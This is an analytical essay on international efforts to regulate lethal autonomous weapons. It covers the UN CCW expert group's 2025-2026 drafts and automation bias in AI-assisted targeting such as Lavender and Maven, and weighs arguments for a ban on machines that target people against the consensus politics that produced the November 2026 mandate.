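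Norway's delegate praised the chair's introduction to the list as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording probably helped the Group reach consensus, but a military lawyer cannot use it to advise whether a munition without an off switch is acceptable.

Smaller ambiguities could matter as much. The draft let a human authorise substantial changes to a weapon's mission parameters, and Belgium's delegate pointed out that this could be any human. An employee of the manufacturer, for example, could approve a new target profile proposed by the weapon without knowing anything about the battle. He asked for the wording "a human operating the system". Israel wanted to remove the reference to a human and prohibit only changes that would violate IHL.

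### When a person only confirms the machine's choice

All these texts treat a person's approval of each strike as the safest arrangement, since their rules don't apply to weapons that require it. Decision-support systems cast doubt on that assumption. Software proposes a target, an officer confirms it and an ordinary aircraft drops the bomb. Formally, a person has made every decision, but she may have added almost nothing to what the software proposed.

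Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about two thirds of cases, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

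Students in a laboratory have less training than intelligence officers and much less at stake. But *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust the algorithm, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the excess trust levelled off among those who knew more. None of these experiments measured officers choosing targets in a war, so they show that the risk is real but not how large it is in that setting.

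In Gaza, the best-known case, the Israeli military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which recommends targets to human analysts. In 2023 the military described the goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A complete match could mean that the software is very accurate or that the analysts have stopped disagreeing with it.

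The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), published in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that a system named Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently.

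Outsiders have not been able to examine the system's logs, so the error rate and the twenty seconds remain allegations, though they are detailed and come from several people who say they took part. If they are accurate, checking the target's sex would catch women the system had marked by mistake, but not men. A 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 names would mean that about 3,700 people were listed wrongly.

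Less is publicly known about the American and Israeli attacks on Iran that began in February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using AI tools to sift large amounts of data, and said humans made the final decisions about what to strike. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, had proposed and ranked hundreds of targets. There is no public information on how long officers spent on each proposal or how often they rejected one.

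Early in the campaign, a strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab, where Iranian officials counted more than 150 dead. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated targeting data. Although this does not show that software selected the school, it shows that an officer's approval is worth little when the officer checks a proposal against the same old records that produced it. More generally, Anews says that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

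The December draft by the GGE on LAWS asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". But the draft covered only autonomous weapons, so it did not apply to an officer who confirms a computer's list. An army could therefore avoid the rules by having someone press a button to give approval. That person might have less real control than a commander who sends a munition into an area of two square kilometres that she knows has no civilians in it.

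Armies could test how well their officers check the targets that software proposes. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An army could do the same in training by adding wrong targets to the software's proposals and counting how many its officers reject. An officer who approves most of them needs more time, better independent information or fewer targets per shift.

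### Whether anyone answers for a wrongful strike

Several delegations defended human control because they wanted somebody to be responsible afterwards. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the worry in *Killer Robots* (2007). Slightly simplified, his argument runs:

1. If a weapon wrongly kills someone, it must be possible to hold somebody responsible for the death.
2. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment.
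3. It is unfair to blame the programmer, who disclosed the weapon's limitations and did not choose this target.
4. It is unfair to blame the commander, who could neither predict nor control the machine's choice.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Governments readily accept that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and the draft of December 2025 included a provision to that effect. Whether a programmer is to blame depends on the facts. For example, a developer who hid a 10% error rate from the army bears a good deal of blame.

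Most of the disagreement concerns the commander. The lawyer Michael Schmitt replied to critics of autonomous weapons in 2013 that a person who decides to use such a weapon remains responsible even if she does not control a particular engagement. If she sends a munition down a road full of lorries when it cannot tell them from tanks, she has launched an indiscriminate attack, even though the software chose which lorry to hit. In the United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate said that international criminal courts already judge such decisions by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done with the information available.

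This answers Sparrow when the commander understands how the weapon behaves, but works less well when it surprises her. If she had good test results, an empty road and a short search, and unusual weather then made every passing lorry match the profile, a court would probably acquit her, and rightly. Sri Lanka's delegate raised the legal difficulty that criminal liability for war crimes depends on intent and knowledge. A commander who was merely careless may therefore escape conviction too.

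Ordinary weapons leave similar gaps in responsibility. In 2015 an American aircraft with a full human crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined sixteen people but charged nobody with a crime, because its investigators concluded that the crew had not known they were firing at a hospital. If Sparrow's first premise required a guilty individual for every wrongful death, it would count against most weapons of war. States can owe compensation for violations by their forces even if nobody proves a commander guilty, although this does little to deter commanders.

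Insisting that the commander is always responsible risks making her a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure in an automated system that she barely controlled. An army might find this convenient because it could buy a weapon that nobody can recall, order a captain to launch it and court-martial her if it hits a bus.

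Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the Group in March, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is too strong as a claim about law, since a court can convict a commander for recklessly giving up control. It is better as a claim about fairness. It is fair to hold a captain responsible for a weapon if she knew what it might hit, could limit it and was free to refuse the mission.

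## Whether machines may be aimed at people

Rules on human control require a commander to judge whether her weapon's limits are tight enough. A simpler rule would let autonomous weapons attack objects but never people. She would then not have to decide how long a munition can safely hunt for enemy soldiers, which is one of her hardest judgements.

In August 2026 the ICRC asked the Group to add a paragraph 35 bis to the set of elements. It would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people in some other way. The Group adopted its elements without that paragraph.

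The quoted words echo the treaty against anti-personnel mines and cover a weapon that fires at whoever trips its sensor. The rest of the paragraph covers more complex weapons, such as a drone that searches for human outlines or uniforms. The paragraph applies to weapons "designed or used" this way, so an army could not avoid the rule by loading a human profile into a munition built to attack tanks.

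The prohibition may have a gap, because paragraph 25 excludes weapons that people send against a specific target. If an officer picks out one man and a drone then searches a city for his face, the prohibition may not apply, even though the drone's profile plainly represents a person. The gap would be much larger if a government could pass off a list of thousands of names as a "specific group of targets".

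### Surrender, wounds and civilian status

The legal argument for the rule has four steps:

1. Nobody may attack civilians, or fighters who are surrendering or too badly hurt to defend themselves.
2. Whether a person has this protection depends on what he is doing and what he intends, which can change in seconds.
3. Sensors and recognition software cannot reliably detect such changes.
4. So a commander who sends a weapon to find and attack people cannot be confident that it will obey the law.

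The first step is settled law, and the second is hard to deny, since a farmer with a rifle may be guarding his sheep. Equipment changes status less often than people do, as the philosopher Zając (2022) points out in *Beyond Deadlock*. He argues that most tanks and aircraft remain lawful targets even after the people inside surrender or collapse, and that warships surrender in ways a machine can recognise. This argument is slightly incomplete, because a munition that hits an abandoned tank may kill the crew standing beside it with their hands up, although the tank itself has not become a civilian object.

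Critics mostly attack the third step, which describes current technology. Zając thinks nobody can know whether software will ever solve the problem, so he prefers renewable moratoria of several years to a permanent ban. Critics can also point to battlefields that all civilians have left. Telling soldiers from civilians is much easier there, but recognising surrender is not. In Ukraine, some Russian soldiers have surrendered to piloted drones, whose operators saw their gestures and led them to Ukrainian lines. Soldiers cannot surrender to a drone that cannot recognise such gestures, which is why the ICRC mentions the old prohibition on denying quarter (refusing to take prisoners).

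Armies could agree on a surrender signal that machines recognise, perhaps a radio beacon or a particular posture. But soldiers might fake it to get close, and an unconscious person could not give it. The legal argument therefore makes a good case for a prohibition now, but it would be much weaker if independent tests showed that machines could recognise surrender and injury.

### Killing without understanding

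The first premise of the moral argument against autonomous weapons is that deliberately killing a person is wrong unless somebody who understands what that means decides that he should die. The other two are that an autonomous weapon understands nothing and that its user never considered the particular person it kills. If all three are true, killing an enemy soldier with such a weapon wrongs him, even if the law allows the attack and the machine makes no mistake.

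Many people find it obvious that machines should not be aimed at humans. Christof Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that lethal autonomous weapons may be unacceptable partly because robots should not have power over life and death. More than 5,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), which opposes letting machines make any decision to take a human life. Human Rights Watch connects this principle to existing law through the Martens Clause, under which the "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" protect people where no specific treaty does.

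The obvious objection is that an artillery shell understands nothing either, but the gunner does, and so does the commander who launches an autonomous weapon. A supporter of the argument can reply that the gunner at least knows where his shell will land. But a gunner who shells a trench rarely knows who is in it, so the third premise would also condemn much ordinary warfare.

The argument is more persuasive for weapons that pick out individuals, because a person choosing whom to shoot can show mercy, although the victim cannot count on it. In his memoir *Good-Bye to All That* (1929), Robert Graves recalled looking through his rifle's telescopic sight and seeing a German soldier bathing. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German.

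Paul Scharre, who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, said in a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute that if a society insists that a person bear the moral weight of each killing, a small number of young men and women will live with the trauma. He also asked what kind of society would fight a war and have nobody sleep badly afterwards, and admitted that he had no easy answer. The moral argument faces a harder problem if machines kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do, because anyone who still wants the prohibition then has to accept additional deaths for the sake of the principle.

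### Cheap weapons that select people

Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, came to see the focus on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he appeals to the self-interest of governments instead:

1. A weapon without a crew or pilot can be tiny and cheap. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, with three grams of explosive, could kill a person at close range.
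2. Nobody has to supervise each weapon, so a few people could launch a million of them from one shipping container.
3. Software could select the victims, for example all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or the members of an ethnic group.
4. Such weapons would therefore be cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction, and even powerful states would be safer without them.

The figure of a million weapons is likely too high, because a standard container carries about 28 tonnes, which allows only 28 grams for each weapon, including its battery and packaging. A much smaller number would still be terrible. Russell adds that an attacker could increase the killing gradually from ten people to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold like the first use of a nuclear weapon.

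When Russell presented the idea in Geneva in 2017, the Russian ambassador called it science fiction and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Russell's main counterexample is the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone the size of a dinner plate. A 2021 report by UN experts said that drones or autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya. That wording leaves open whether a Kargu chose any target by itself. Russell also calls the attacks a violation of military necessity, but retreating fighters are normally lawful targets unless they surrender. Libya is weak evidence for his forecast. Cheap drones and software that recognises people are now ordinary products, which is much better evidence.

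A more serious objection is that armed groups do not obey treaties. Zając thinks a terrorist could already strap a bomb to a delivery drone, and GovAI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Need to be Regulated* accepts that nobody can prevent people from developing basic systems independently. It recommends restricting the transfer of advanced hardware and software. A political scientist who replied to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* would also start with transfer restrictions. He thinks major powers rarely give up an important weapon they cannot replace, and that they could renounce biological weapons because they had nuclear ones.

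Export controls and a prohibition can work together. A workshop may make hundreds of crude drones, but making a million good ones would take an industry, and industries mostly produce weapons that governments are willing to buy. If governments stopped buying such drones, armed groups would have fewer to steal or copy.

Police forces are also likely to buy autonomous weapons. The ICRC warns that anti-personnel weapons developed for war may end up in policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. In peacetime, officers may kill only to stop an imminent threat to themselves or others. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* points out that a machine has no life to defend, so it could kill only to protect a bystander. A flying machine probably couldn't arrest anyone, so it could only kill the suspect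 or do nothing.

### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares machines with real soldiers, who are often frightened, exhausted and angry. If a man at a checkpoint reaches into his coat, a soldier may shoot because waiting to see what he takes out could be fatal. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until the man fires. It doesn't avenge dead friends, and it can record what everyone around it does. That record could matter because *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who hurt or killed an innocent person.

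Arkin accepts that machines will make mistakes, but argues that they could eventually make fewer than soldiers do, and that using them would then save civilian lives. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he described an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against legal rules and blocks those that break them. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes his case for moral gains from autonomous weapons as by far the most compelling. He has also argued for a pause on deployment, as recorded in the title of a 2014 argument map, *Ron Arkin's 2013 argument for a moratorium on deployment, but no ban*.

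Russell replies that the number of wrongful attacks depends on how often armies attack as well as on how accurate the machines are. If machines make half as many errors per attack but armies attack five times as often, there will be two and a half times as many wrongful attacks. Armies might well attack more often if they risk no soldiers. The governor also cannot apply the rule on surrender unless its sensors can recognise surrender, which returns to the third step of the legal argument.

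Arkin's comparison also leaves out the remote pilot. She is in no danger at the checkpoint, so she can wait as long as a robot can, and an ethical governor could block her unlawful shots. Paragraph 35 bis would forbid machines to select people but would still allow them to block a shot. Armies could therefore have most of the benefits Arkin describes without letting machines choose whom to attack. They would lose the ability to attack people when the radio link fails.

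Armies may highly value the ability to aim autonomous weapons at people. Zając wrote in 2022 that most of the military advantage of these weapons would come from attacking equipment, so armies would lose little by not targeting soldiers. Since then, small assault groups on foot or on motorcycles have become common in Ukraine, and an army that can't send autonomous drones after them gives up more than he assumed.

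The prohibition is less of a disadvantage for an army defending a fixed position. An attacker who runs at four metres a second needs 75 seconds to cross 300 metres of open ground. In that time a soldier could make about nine decisions, if she takes eight seconds over each like the sailor on the ship. Radio jamming would not matter if a cable connected her to the gun. If twenty attackers appear at once, she can select them as a group, which paragraph 25 allows. Most drones far beyond the front have no such cable, so the prohibition would put an army that uses them at a real disadvantage.

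### A tank, a border gun and a soldier with a launcher

A weapon that targets tanks complies with paragraph 35 bis because its profile represents a vehicle, but a successful strike will probably kill the three or four people inside. Critics rightly object that the rule depends on what the machine has to recognise, not on who dies. This fits the legal argument, since a tank is easier to identify than a combatant, and the security argument, since nobody can massacre a city's inhabitants with weapons that respond only to tanks. It fits the moral argument badly, because a tank gunner is as much a person as a rifleman. A supporter might reply that the gunner can leave the tank, but he may get no warning.

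The ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a wider rule in *Terminating the Terminator*, published by the technology think tank IEET. He wanted a responsible person in the loop for any offensive strike "that harms a human". This rule would protect the gunner too, but it would also restrict offensive weapons that attack crewed ships and radar stations, including some that armies already own. Governments would find it much harder to accept than paragraph 35 bis.

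Paragraph 35 bis would prohibit even a sentry gun on a closed border. This looks like the best case for an exception, because the gun stays in one place and fences and signs keep most civilians away. The army could keep the gun if it only alerted a soldier, who then decided whether to fire.

That soldier is worth paying for, because the people who cross closed borders include refugees, lost farmers and deserters. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the line at Panmunjom while his own side shot at him. An autonomous gun on the southern side with "person moving south" as its target profile would have shot at him too. If the two countries are at peace, the police rules on lethal force also apply. Those rules require a threat to life, which crossing a border does not by itself create.

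The soldier with a launcher is the hardest of these cases. His anti-aircraft missile is a military object, and an army could build a target profile from the shape of the tube alone. It could then claim that its drone attacks launchers and that the men carrying them are incidental, like the crew of a tank. If that argument holds for launchers, it also holds for rifles, which nearly every infantryman carries. A drone that targets rifles might attack a soldier who has slung his over his back to surrender, or a child with a toy gun, the example Human Rights Watch used when it first asked Russell for his support.

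The ICRC can partly answer this by pointing to the words "presence" and "proximity", since a person is usually with such a launcher. A clearer text would treat anything a person holds or wears as part of that person. The drone could then still attack a launcher standing on a tripod. Motorcycles would remain a problem, because the heat profile of a moving motorcycle normally includes the rider.

### Russell's size limit

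According to Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston in late 2019. After a seemingly unproductive discussion, they considered requiring autonomous weapons to have a minimum weight and explosive payload. This would ban small anti-personnel weapons while letting major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell cites the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as a precedent. It banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams after a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that burst inside the body.

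If each weapon had to weigh at least five kilograms, a figure invented for illustration, the container that might have held a million weapons could hold at most 5,600. A minimum weight is also much easier to check than a prohibition on human target profiles. Inspectors can weigh a drone, but armies can mask their use of lethal autonomy, as Wallach observed in Communications of the ACM.

The limit also has drawbacks. It would require any autonomous weapon that attacks people to carry a larger charge, which would endanger more bystanders. Scharre warned in his interview that bans based on technical details often age badly. An early ban on poison gas covered gas fired in shells, so in the First World War German troops released it from canisters. Russell himself calls the size limit "better than nothing" but far from ideal, because states would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to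 kill. He also expects manufacturers to press for smaller weapons and a black market to emerge.

In 2022 he wrote that small-group consensus, like his other efforts, had produced little progress. The Group's December 2025 draft set no minimum weight or payload.

### The 2019 moratorium proposal

In October 2019, Arkin, Russell, Scharre and several other researchers published *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. They disagreed about a permanent ban but proposed a five-year, renewable moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Research on reducing harm to civilians could continue. For Arkin, the moratorium left time to find out whether machines could outperform soldiers, and for Russell, it would stop the small weapons he feared before anyone mass-produced them.

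The moratorium would not have covered weapons aimed at vehicles or other equipment. The proposal also listed possible exceptions, including supervised guns that defend bases from fixed positions, and weapons above a certain explosive weight that target hand-held arms such as rifles and anti-tank launchers. These exceptions could allow some border guns and many attacks on soldiers with launchers, both of which the ICRC would prohibit. Because of the weight condition, the moratorium would still cover Russell's tiny quadcopters. The compromise addresses the security argument much better than the legal one, since a larger drone that targets rifles is no better at recognising surrender.

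Zając described the proposal as a "minimal compromise solution" and called for a longer list of restrictions, including moratoria on targeting people and on producing autonomous weapons below a certain size. He thought it immoral to delay such measures in the hope of a complete ban. States adopted neither his list nor the researchers' five-year moratorium. If the moratorium had begun when the researchers proposed it, it would have come up for renewal in October 2024. Almost two years after that date, the Group adopted elements that contain no rule against targeting people.

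## Why states have agreed on elements but not on a treaty

A government that builds autonomous weapons would have to accept limits on them under a treaty, in return for mostly promises that it cannot check. Governments without such weapons would give up very little and gain some protection against those that have them. The CCW includes both kinds of government and decides by consensus, so any text it adopts has to be acceptable to the least willing party.

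Every state could accept the elements of September 2026 because they are not binding. The least willing governments probably agreed partly because they want the subject to stay in the CCW. If the talks there collapsed, the states that want a treaty might write one in a forum where Russia and the United States have no veto. Agreeing to a weak text every few years is an easy way to prevent that.

Delegates disagree about whether existing law is enough, whether new rules should be binding, and whether the CCW is the only proper place to write them. Governments combine their answers in different ways. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, South Africa's delegate asked for a clear mandate to negotiate and, in the same speech, warned against moving the subject outside the CCW.

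### How one objection becomes a veto

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but the principles did not require any army to change anything.

A more ambitious attempt failed in 2021. The Group's chair that year, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, wanted an agreed report for the review conference. Some delegations, especially India and Cuba, objected to most of his draft, so he had to issue it as a summary under his sole responsibility. The conference then had little of substance to build on, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Cuba was calling for a binding protocol by September 2026, so states that block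 a text do not always oppose a treaty.

In many international bodies, a chair who cannot bring everyone along can call a vote. The CCW's parties have no such remedy, even for a dispute about their agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office thinks that consensus there "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU*, quotes her argument that this gives disproportionate power to anyone willing to withhold agreement. (Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an organisation that supports a treaty.)

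If each of the 128 parties had only a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, and they decided independently, the chance that nobody objected would be about 28%. Real objections are less random, and a chair can often bargain them away, but the calculation helps explain why negotiators remove anything that might upset anyone. Belgium's delegate called this habit a "consensus spree" in March 2026 (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

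The consensus rule also hides what governments want. Once one government has objected to a proposal, others that dislike it can keep quiet, or even publicly regret its failure. Outsiders can tell that at least one government opposed a blocked proposal, but not how many did.

The Guardian said in November that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). This is nearly right. The parties added a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, but it does not prohibit any weapons.

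### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's position that existing law suffices is stronger than its critics usually allow. International humanitarian law already forbids attacking a bus full of families with any weapon. A special rule for autonomous weapons adds something only if it forbids what the general rules permit or settles what they leave unclear, and a vague rule may do neither. Reaching Critical Will reported that Russia made this complaint in 2025 about "context-appropriate human judgment and control", calling the phrase subjective and open to different interpretations.

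States that want new rules reply that the general ones leave a lot unclear. Lawyers who fully accept Additional Protocol I still disagree about whether a commander may send a munition she cannot recall on a six-hour search. In March 2026 Pakistan urged the Group to consider whether a safeguard could meet the challenges of this century, not whether its wording already appears in IHL. The ICRC added that the text should both clarify how existing rules apply and set out specific new measures.

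The United States is closer to the middle than its reputation suggests. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that the Group needed more time to work out how existing IHL rules apply to these weapons and when states should review modified weapons. This work would be unnecessary if the law were already clear. The United States seems to want states to explain existing law without adding to it.

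Israel and Türkiye hold similar views. In 2025 Israel joined Russia and the United States in opposing the phrase about judgement and control, and in 2026 it wanted a list of measures that armies could choose from. Its drafting proposals imply a reasonable argument that precautions suited to a drone over a city may not suit a ship's gun, so a fixed list would be too weak for the drone or unworkable for the gun. Türkiye accepted the elements on the understanding that they add nothing to existing law. A government that believes this has no reason to block the elements or to want a treaty.

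### Whether new rules should bind

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed to states to finish negotiating a treaty of binding prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), they repeated the call in May 2025 at the General Assembly's first meeting on the subject, which officials from 96 countries attended. Delegates referred to another renewal of the appeal in September 2026. Neither Guterres nor Spoljaric has a vote in the CCW, but their appeals gave the treaty's supporters a deadline to cite.

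These supporters argue that governments now disagree about what they are willing to accept, and that more study will not change this. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Mexico's delegate said the time had come "to move from deliberation to negotiation". New Zealand's delegate thought a binding instrument would set common standards and last longer than any alternative.

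National policies are easy to change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its own directive within 90 days, though it had not published a new version by late September. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarizes Washington Post reporting, notes that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble ones that American diplomats had just removed from the UN text. Perhaps the United States objects less to the provisions than to making them an obligation to other governments. The current administration may also dislike the provisions themselves, in which case the revised directive would probably weaken or drop them.

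The American argument for going slowly is partly practical. The delegate said that drafting an instrument would require more legal and technical detail than before, so it would take several years, more sessions and specialised subgroups. The delegate also wanted governments to tell one another how they apply the law to these weapons, which would inform the drafting and build confidence even if no instrument followed. In November the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Armies may well follow a modest text they helped to write more closely than a strict one written against their wishes. But five years is a long time for this technology, and the resulting instrument would place no legal obligation on any government.

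India's delegate said that states "inhabit different security realities" and that "stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided". India wants time for further deliberation, and a forum where governments can compare how they put the elements into practice. A rule that would hardly affect Austria's security could do serious harm to India's, since India has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours. Yet one of those neighbours, Pakistan, supports negotiations. A country with a smaller arms industry than its rival may gain more from mutual limits than it loses, so security threats can also lead a state to want a treaty.

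China told the preparatory meeting that it supports "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate", but it did not say there whether the rules should be legally binding. In The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". As long as Russia and the United States object to a treaty, China can sound open to one without having to decide whether it would join.

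Ukraine's position is harder to explain by incentives alone. It needs these weapons more urgently than almost any other country, yet the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that it supported a protocol or would have accepted one. Ukraine risked little by agreeing to negotiate, because the CCW could adopt a protocol only with Russia's consent. Its position therefore doesn't show whether it would accept limits that Russia had rejected.

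### What the September text lost and gained

The Group had 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, but it settled much of the final text in a few hours. The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that American and Russian diplomats pressed for heavy cuts on the last day. The meeting was closed, the UN's cameras were off and civil society observers had left. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in each of the other delegations, and small delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

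The main losses were:

- the four terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability;
- references to the design and development of autonomous weapons;
- references to ethical considerations;
- references to international law other than IHL, which matters for policing because human rights law governs it;
- a requirement that a person review targets selected by artificial intelligence before a strike;
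- an explicit prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

Most of these claims come from Human Rights Watch, which blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports the Washington Post's finding about the review of targets. At the preparatory meeting, Brazil's delegate complained about the loss of the prohibition.

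Türkiye, India and Britain also had doubts about some of the four terms, which helped Russia and the United States. Brazil's delegate appears to have been wrong in saying that all previous drafts had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability. Reaching Critical Will noted that participants in informal talks early in 2026 were already complaining that such language had disappeared. Supporters had got the terms back into the draft without agreeing on what they meant, which made them easy to trade away.

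France's delegate pointed to other gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons, technical details of testing, and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. A provision on mission parameters seems to have remained, perhaps in a weaker form than France wanted.

In return for these cuts, the states that want a treaty got four that don't, Russia, the United States, India and Israel, to join a consensus on which weapons the subject covers, the need for control and human judgement, and responsibility for what the weapons do. The American delegate said the paragraphs on the human element reflected "critical advances in our collective thinking". These governments will now find it awkward to claim that nobody knows what an autonomous weapon is.

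Delegations disagree about whether the two-tier approach survived. Spain's delegate said it did and that every delegation had come to accept it, while Cuba's delegate regretted its removal. The structure seems to have stayed, but the prohibitions within it lost much of their detail.

Whether this was a good compromise depends on how states use the text. Germany's delegate said that after a few nights' rest it looked like an excellent result, given how many ways the process could have been derailed. Austria's delegate called it well below expectations. If states treat the elements as a minimum, supporters of a treaty can try to restore the missing provisions in the next round. But Russia and the United States can now point out that everyone accepted a text without those provisions, and ask why anyone needs them.

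### Five days in November

Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on the morning it opened, 16 November, in a dispute about observers. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and it had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only in one segment at the end of each day, in a "non-politicised manner", and wanted an assurance that the segment would stop if any party complained.

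Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and Germany objected that one delegation would be taking over the conference president's powers. The United States and Panama also opposed the conditions. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

Russia's quarrel with the European Union was probably more than a delaying tactic, because Russia had used the same conditions to stall two other CCW meetings the week before, on mines and on explosive remnants of war. But the quarrel was also convenient, because the conference lost formal sessions and moved much of its work behind closed doors. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted afterwards that procedural disputes had prevented any review of how parties were implementing the convention, according to Anews.

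Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules before the conference began. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says that a clear majority at first backed a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028, while about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. He then traces how the proposal weakened:

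1. By Thursday evening, its main words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and develop new rules "where appropriate". Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
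3. During the night, this became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about 2 a.m., delegates were looking at a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

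The mixture of binding and non-binding provisions was a serious attempt at compromise. France had been seeking support for it, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, and Switzerland had said in September that it was open to the idea. The binding part could have included limits that nearly every army already observes, leaving disputed details of testing to the non-binding part.

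Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow that allowed him to accept any "negotiations". If this was true, it strengthened his position, because nobody could persuade him to concede something he had no power to concede. His opponents were free to compromise, so they made concessions.

Supporters of a treaty also had a reason to avoid complete failure. The Group's mandate was about to expire, and without a new decision its work would have ended. The Greek outlet Infocom reported that one diplomat from a country that wants new law called the outcome disappointing but said it could have been much worse. Russia also had a reason to want a decision, because it had told the preparatory meeting that it wanted the Group to continue as "a forum for discussions". But the treaty's supporters seem to have feared failure more than Russia did.

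### What "elaborate" commits states to

The new mandate gives the Group of Governmental Experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group may also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

Under the previous mandate, the Group only had to "consider and formulate" a set of elements. It now has to write the instrument, and the parties have put the instrument's legal status on the agenda. This is progress, though less than the 2 a.m. text would have brought.

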